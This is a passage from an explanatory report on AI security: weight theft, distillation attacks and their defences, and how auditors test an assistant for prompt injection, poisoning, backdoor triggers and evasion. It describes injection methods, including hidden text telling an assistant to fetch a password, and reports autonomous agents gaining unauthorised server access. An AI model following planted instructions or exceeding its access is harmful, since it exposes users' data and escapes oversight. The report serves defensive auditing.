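A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a publisher can also sign a model that they deliberately backdoored or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Checking signatures is still worth automating. A company should also record the hash of its own fine-tuned model at the end of training and compare it each time a server loads the file, because an intruder who can write to the storage could swap the model without stealing anything. Few accounts need permission to change a finished model,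 even where many servers need to read it.

The software that loads and runs the model needs the same care. RAND's list of attack vectors includes exploiting existing flaws in machine learning software and deliberately tampering with it.

According to Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, two autonomous OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access in July 2026 to the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. That access alone does not show that the agents copied or altered any of the models stored there.

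### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Someone sends the teacher a large number of prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … and saves its answers *y*₁, *y*₂, … They then look for student weights φ that minimise

−log P(*y*₁ | *x*₁; φ) − log P(*y*₂ | *x*₂; φ) − …

Distillation is ordinary fine-tuning of one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. Developers often do it with their own models to make a cheaper version of a large one. The student can differ from the teacher in architecture, size and weights, whereas model extraction tries to recover properties of the original model.

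None of the controls on the weight file stop distillation, because the person doing it uses the same access as any customer. The limit on outgoing data doesn't help either. According to the commentary, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the student model measurably better at high-risk tasks, which include coding, cyber-offence and biology. At 5,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would total about 200 megabytes. Sending them at 1 megabit a second would take 27 minutes, compared with 93 days for the weights.

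A distilled copy is usually less complete than a stolen one, because the student model learns only from the original model's answers to the attacker's prompts. The queries and the training also cost money. But the attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and can spread the queries over many accounts so that each looks like a normal customer's.

Anthropic tries to make the transcripts less useful for training. A model's reasoning helps a student model more than its final answer does, because it shows how to reach the answer. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default given customers a summary of the reasoning. For Fable 5, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rewrites the text produced between tool calls, replacing each passage of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

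To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. With the defences on, the models improved clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. The August report called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them. An attacker might, for instance, ask the model to explain its work in the final answer, which Anthropic can't shorten without frustrating paying customers.

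Developers can also limit access by verifying customers' identities and keeping records long enough to spot a campaign spread over many requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. A hospital or law firm that chose a provider for keeping no records would have to accept that its prompts stay for a month on the provider's servers, where an intruder could find them.

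## How security audits test AI systems

A security audit of the purchasing assistant covers the model weights, everything the assistant reads and everything it can do. Suppose the company runs the assistant on an openly released model that it fine-tuned on its own records, and uses a machine-learning filter to keep phishing out of the mailbox. The auditor then has to test for prompt injection, poisoning, adversarial inputs and theft of the weights.

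### From inventory to retest

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a free guide to simulating attacks on AI systems, describes the steps from defining the scope to checking the repairs. Together with the usual parts of a security audit, they give roughly this order:

1. The auditor lists every model and its version, the data it learned from or retrieves, its tools and the accounts those tools use.
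2. The auditor draws up a threat model, which records who could attack the system, by what route and for what purpose.
3. The auditor reviews permissions and logs.
4. Scanners check software libraries, exposed network services and model files for known flaws.
5. Penetration testers try to break in.
6. The auditor reports the findings, the company repairs the flaws and the testers attack again.

The inventory is easy to get wrong because staff forget things, such as a calendar connection that someone added for a trial. Comparing their list with cloud bills and login records should reveal some of what they left out.

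An auditor can start the threat model from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends it because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques and began grading them by the evidence for their use. The grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in research. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that the website now has a filter for these grades. An auditor who is short of time could begin with the techniques that have the strongest evidence of use but shouldn't drop the others, since researchers knew most of the techniques in EchoLeak long before anyone combined them against Copilot.

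The permission review should test the search program separately from the model. The auditor logs in as a purchasing clerk and searches the document index for salary files. If the index returns one, the system fails the test, even if the model would not have used it. The auditor also deletes a document and searches again, because a copy may remain in the index or a cache.

To test the logs, the auditor can pick a request from the previous day and ask the security team to reconstruct it. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the date, time, user, inputs, outputs and model version. For an agent, the log must also include the retrieved passages and the tool calls. The team passes if it can explain why the assistant sent a particular message, and if the assistant's account can't alter or delete the record.

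The scan should include the programs that open suppliers' PDF and Office files. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of these programs can get into the system before the model has processed anything. The auditor also checks the format, signature and hash of the model files.

AI systems don't respond the same way every time, so the final report should give the number of attempts and successes for each attack, along with the steps to reproduce it. It should also list anything the testers didn't cover. OWASP AI Exchange treats an untested route into the document store as a finding, which makes it harder to present a short audit as a thorough one. In the retest, the testers should use reworded attacks as well as the original ones, because the fix may have blocked only the original wording.

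### Planted text at every entry point

Testers look for prompt injection by planting text wherever an outsider could, such as in an email, an attachment, a calendar invitation, a file in a shared folder or a supplier's web page. The text has to reach the assistant by its normal route. If a tester pastes it into the chat window, it skips the mail filter and the search ranking, and the model may treat it as the user's request. The testers then ask ordinary questions, such as whether a delivery date has changed. They should also plant text in documents that match those questions poorly, since the search program sometimes selects unexpected passages.

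Each attack needs its own check of what the system did. In one of OWASP AI Exchange's examples, the tester adds hidden white text to a support ticket, telling the assistant to retrieve a database password. The tester then checks whether the assistant called the password tool and afterwards took any action that sends data outside. For the purchasing assistant, testers would examine sent messages, saved files and outgoing network requests. They would also keep watching after the conversation ends, because in ReLeak's file attack the data left only when a background process opened the document. The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack worked, because models sometimes warn about an injection and follow it anyway.

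Testers start with known attacks, then adapt them to the company's tools, vary the wording and revise whatever fails, for an agreed number of attempts or days. They also need to test long conversations separately, because a model that refuses an instruction in the first message may follow it by the tenth. If employees have to approve risky actions, the testers should include a few malicious requests among many ordinary ones. Anthropic found that its own staff often missed malicious commands, which suggests that many companies would do badly on this test.

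Probably the most useful test leaves out the model. The tester assumes that an injection has already worked and sends the resulting tool call, such as an email to a stranger with a contract attached, directly to the software that checks permissions. If a fixed rule refuses the call, it will do so no matter how the model was fooled. The result also remains valid after a model update, as long as the rule and the surrounding software stay the same. If the only protection is a sentence in the system prompt, the call will go through.

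Under the OWASP AI Exchange's criterion, a system fails if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The system may still pass if the attack triggers an alert and staff would respond in time. This criterion is reasonable but leaves room for judgment, so the company should set the limits before it sees the results. For example, it could require that no test call sends a file outside the company or changes a supplier's bank details, but accept a few odd summaries. It should also require the assistant to answer most of a set of ordinary delivery questions correctly, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would pass.

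### Why a clean poisoning test is weak evidence

The auditor first finds out who can write to each data source, then tries to write to it. A tester uses the account of a supplier or junior employee to add a document with false bank details, then checks whether it changes the assistant's answers. The tester also forges the document's author or date to see whether the assistant gives it more weight. The company passes if unauthorised accounts can't write to trusted folders, if it can trace every document and training record to its source, and if it can remove a bad document or return to an earlier model.

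The OWASP AI Exchange lists ordinary performance testing as a way to detect a poisoned model. Such testing may catch general damage, but a backdoor leaves answers to normal prompts almost unchanged. Testers therefore need to try likely triggers, such as file paths that contain the company's name, and compare the assistant's tool calls with and without them.

There are far too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion three-word phrases, so a million tests would cover one in 125 million. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, and the tests would find one backdoor in ten. After a clean result, the chance is

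P(backdoor | clean result) = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%

An auditor learns very little from a clean trigger test, so the audit should give more weight to the records of where the data came from and the limits on what the assistant can do.

### Accuracy under a stated budget of changes

For the phishing filter, the relevant measure is accuracy when an attacker may alter the input within a fixed budget. If *A*(*x*) is the set of permitted changes to an email *x* with the true label *y*, then

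robust accuracy = share of test emails for which the filter answers *y* after every change in *A*(*x*)

The attack budget might allow an attacker to add five sentences and replace ten words, as long as the link to the fake login page still works. Testers can't try every permitted change. If they find an evasion for 12 of 100 phishing emails, robust accuracy on the 100 emails is at most 88%, and a better search could find more evasions. A robust accuracy figure is therefore almost meaningless without the budget, the number of queries and the search method.

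OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting with the strongest attack that is realistic for the likely attacker. Testers use the tested model's weights only if that attacker could get them. Otherwise, they first use the model's outputs and then a substitute model. In the guide's example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photo, and outsiders don't have its weights. Attacks that use the model's outputs cause no serious harm, so the testers train a substitute on a database of horse photos. They use it to develop a harmful change to the input, which also fools the original model. The system fails the test because the likely attacker could have done the same.

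Auditors also check whether the system limits how many variations an attacker can try, for example by blocking an account that submits hundreds of near-identical emails. The pass mark should depend on the harm a successful attack could cause. A face login can fail the audit for accepting a single fake. A mail filter always misses some phishing, so it makes more sense to set a minimum robust accuracy for the filter and require a second check before anyone pays an invoice.

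### Drills for the weight file

To audit the weights, the auditor first lists every person and program that can read the file and asks why each one needs access. The auditor then tries to open the file from an account that shouldn't have access. To test the rule that employees can't approve their own requests, an employee with two accounts requests access from one and tries to approve it from the other. The auditor can also check hardware-based encryption and version monitoring, two controls in RAND's catalogue. If the company rents the model, the auditor instead checks the API keys and the administrator accounts at the provider.

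The transfer limit and the alarm need a live drill, because each depends on the other. The tester puts a file of random data, the same size as the model, on the server that holds the weights and starts copying it to an outside address. The loss is

data lost = outgoing speed × time until someone stops the transfer

A drill can test how quickly a company stops a simulated theft of model weights. If the model takes up 16 gigabytes and data leaves the network at 100 megabits a second, a security team that needs 15 minutes to stop the transfer loses about 11 gigabytes. At 10 megabits a second, it loses about 1.1 gigabytes. The company passes if the transfer stops before an agreed amount of data has left. Few people should know about the drill beforehand, and it should also be run at night, since a thief can choose the hour.

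### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers draw 300 injections independently from the same large pool and none succeeds. If the true success rate for that pool is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 tries of an attack fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. For *n* tries without a success, this upper bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tries. One success in 300 tries raises the bound to about 1.6%.

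Repeating an attack gives testers less information than trying a new one. If 300 tries consist of ten injections used 30 times each, and every injection either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. If all the tries fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 26%, the same as for ten tries. Repeats do help measure how reliably a particular injection works, but an audit report should state how many different injections the testers used.

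The test puts an upper limit on the average success rate of injections in the testers' pool, but an attacker who adapts is looking for a single injection with a very high success rate. Suppose one injection in 10,000 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is then 0.01%, and 300 random tries have a 97% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who tries 10,000 drafts on a private copy of the assistant has a 63% chance of finding it, and can then use it on the real assistant every time. Feedback from failed attempts makes the search faster.

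Auditors can get a valid bound on the success rate of adaptive attacks by counting attackers instead of attempts. If ten separate teams each spend a week attacking the assistant and all fail, the chance that a similar team would succeed in a week is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to below 5% would require 59 teams, all of which fail. Few companies could afford this, and the bound would still apply only to teams with similar skills and a week to spend.

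A good result may no longer hold after a model update, because the 300 tries tested the old weights. The new model may be better on average and still follow an injection that the old one ignored. Changes to the system prompt, tools or permissions can have the same effect. The testers can repeat all 300 tries after each update, but each repeat is another chance to pass a vulnerable model. A model on which 1% of attacks succeed has a 4.9% chance of passing the test. If a provider releases twelve such models in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 45%. A company that rents a model should therefore choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun the tests before switching.

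### Results from red-team programmes

A red team attacks a system as a real adversary would, usually with more freedom than testers have in a routine test. In the published results from the US government's AI testing institute, the Gray Swan competition and OpenAI's GPT-Red, skilled attackers nearly always found a way in. If testers spend two days on a company's assistant and find nothing, they may not have tried hard enough to show that it is safe.

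Google's small test with its standard protections on is closer to what a company would want from an audit. Attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, or 7.5%. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 16%, which leaves the level of risk quite uncertain.

Most published red-team tests examine a model in simulated tasks. They leave out a particular company's shared folders, forgotten accounts and approval habits, which take up much of the work in an audit. Companies have good reason to keep full audit reports secret, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Once they have repaired the flaws, they could still publish the number of attempts, the time testers spent and the model version.

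### What the standards and the law require

A company planning an audit can draw on two NIST projects, the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* and the *Cyber SI Profile* (formerly the Cyber AI Profile). It can also use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, MITRE ATLAS and Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is the only one of these sources that is law.

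| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Calls for simulated attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Security controls for five uses of AI, including assistants and agents | Concept paper and one outline | Not settled |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity goals for protecting and using AI | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI risks | Published in 2023; certification available | No fixed attack test |
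| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not explicitly |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | 32 tests of applications, models, infrastructure and data | Version 1.0, November 2025 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, mitigations and case studies | Monthly updates | No; it helps testers plan them |

NIST's overlays would select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue, and the one for single agents would suit the purchasing assistant best. NIST aimed to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project page listed only the concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. Companies can choose which suggestions to adopt. The renaming in October 2026 followed an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence"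 instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so companies may need to search for both names.

The Cyber AI Profile is further along. *NIST IR 8596* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is the preliminary draft, and NIST held working sessions on its content and usability in April and May 2026. NIST has not yet released a final version.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a widely used standard for managing AI, and people often mistake its certificate for a security test. William (2026) explains in *What does ISO 42001 certification require for AI security?* that the standard requires assigned roles, a risk assessment, internal audits and management reviews. The certifier first examines the documents, then checks whether the organisation follows them, and returns for surveillance audits. It can award a certificate without testing how an AI assistant responds to a malicious email. Likewise, a company can pass a technical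 test even if nobody there is responsible for fixing flaws found later.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets extra rules for certifiers on auditors' technical competence and how much time an audit needs. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, includes a ban on consulting for certification clients about AI, information security, data protection or risk management. This removes one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

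Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* lists four Amazon services certified in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025 and two Microsoft products later that year. Anthropic's certificate is compatible with the Cathedral intrusion, because a well-managed company can still have a vulnerability in its third-party software. A buyer should ask which products a certificate covers and also request the results of recent attacks on those products.

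### Article 15 and its unfinished standard

*Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it arguably counts as an adversarial input because it is designed to make a model err. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate.

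These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The purchasing assistant would probably fall outside both groups.

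The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without saying how to measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A technical standard could supply some of the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, has separate clauses on poisoning tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and the events that should trigger a new test. It allows alternative measures if a provider can justify them. It leaves conventional security to other standards, so an audit based on it alone would miss problems such as an outdated mail server.

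The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards may skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments are held over for the next version. Companies would get a standard sooner, but known problems could remain in the first edition. CEN-CENELEC adopted a related quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

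### Choosing tests and tools

OWASP's testing guide comes closest to a plan for the technical part of an audit. It has 14 tests for applications, 7 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. They include tests for indirect prompt injection, evasion, poisoned fine-tuning data and theft of a model during development. Some of the tests concern bias or toxic language, so a security auditor wouldn't need all 32. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, which means it is at an early stage.

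No single tool covers the whole list. OWASP AI Exchange's review of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox marks four of 15 threats as covered. These include evasion but neither form of prompt injection. The review lists two other tools, Foolbox and DeepSec, as covering only evasion. An auditor who runs only one well-known tool and reports no findings may not have tested the assistant's most exposed entry points.

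### Whether outside audits should be mandatory

The best argument for mandatory outside audits is that customers can't see enough to judge a vendor for themselves. Vendors decide which of their own test results to publish, and a company that uses Copilot can't inspect Microsoft's filters or search its servers for earlier attacks. An outside auditor with access to the product could do both. Testing a product thoroughly once would also be cheaper than having each of the thousands of companies that use it repeat a weaker test.

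Critics reply that compulsory audits reward paperwork, and they are partly right. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes after a very easy test. Documents are also cheaper to produce and check than test attacks, so a company that only wants to comply may spend its money on written policies instead of removing an agent's unnecessary permissions. Small companies would find the cost of compulsory audits hardest to bear.

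That is a good reason to be careful about what the law requires, but it does little to justify letting vendors test only themselves. A better rule would require outsiders to run technical tests on widely used products and high-risk systems, with a published summary of how long the attackers spent, how many attempts they made, which model version they tested and which attack routes nobody tested. A small firm that rents an assistant would then need to check only its own permissions, folders and accounts.

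Vendors could still hire lenient testers. A regulator could guard against this by having someone plant flaws in a test copy of the product without telling the auditors, much as DARPA did in its competition. If the auditors found only four of ten planted flaws, their failure to find others would be weak evidence that the product is secure. Nobody has yet shown that mandatory AI audits reduce break-ins, and public incident records are too sparse to compare audited and unaudited companies. It would therefore make sense to start with a few large vendors and see whether the audits find serious flaws that the vendors' own tests missed.
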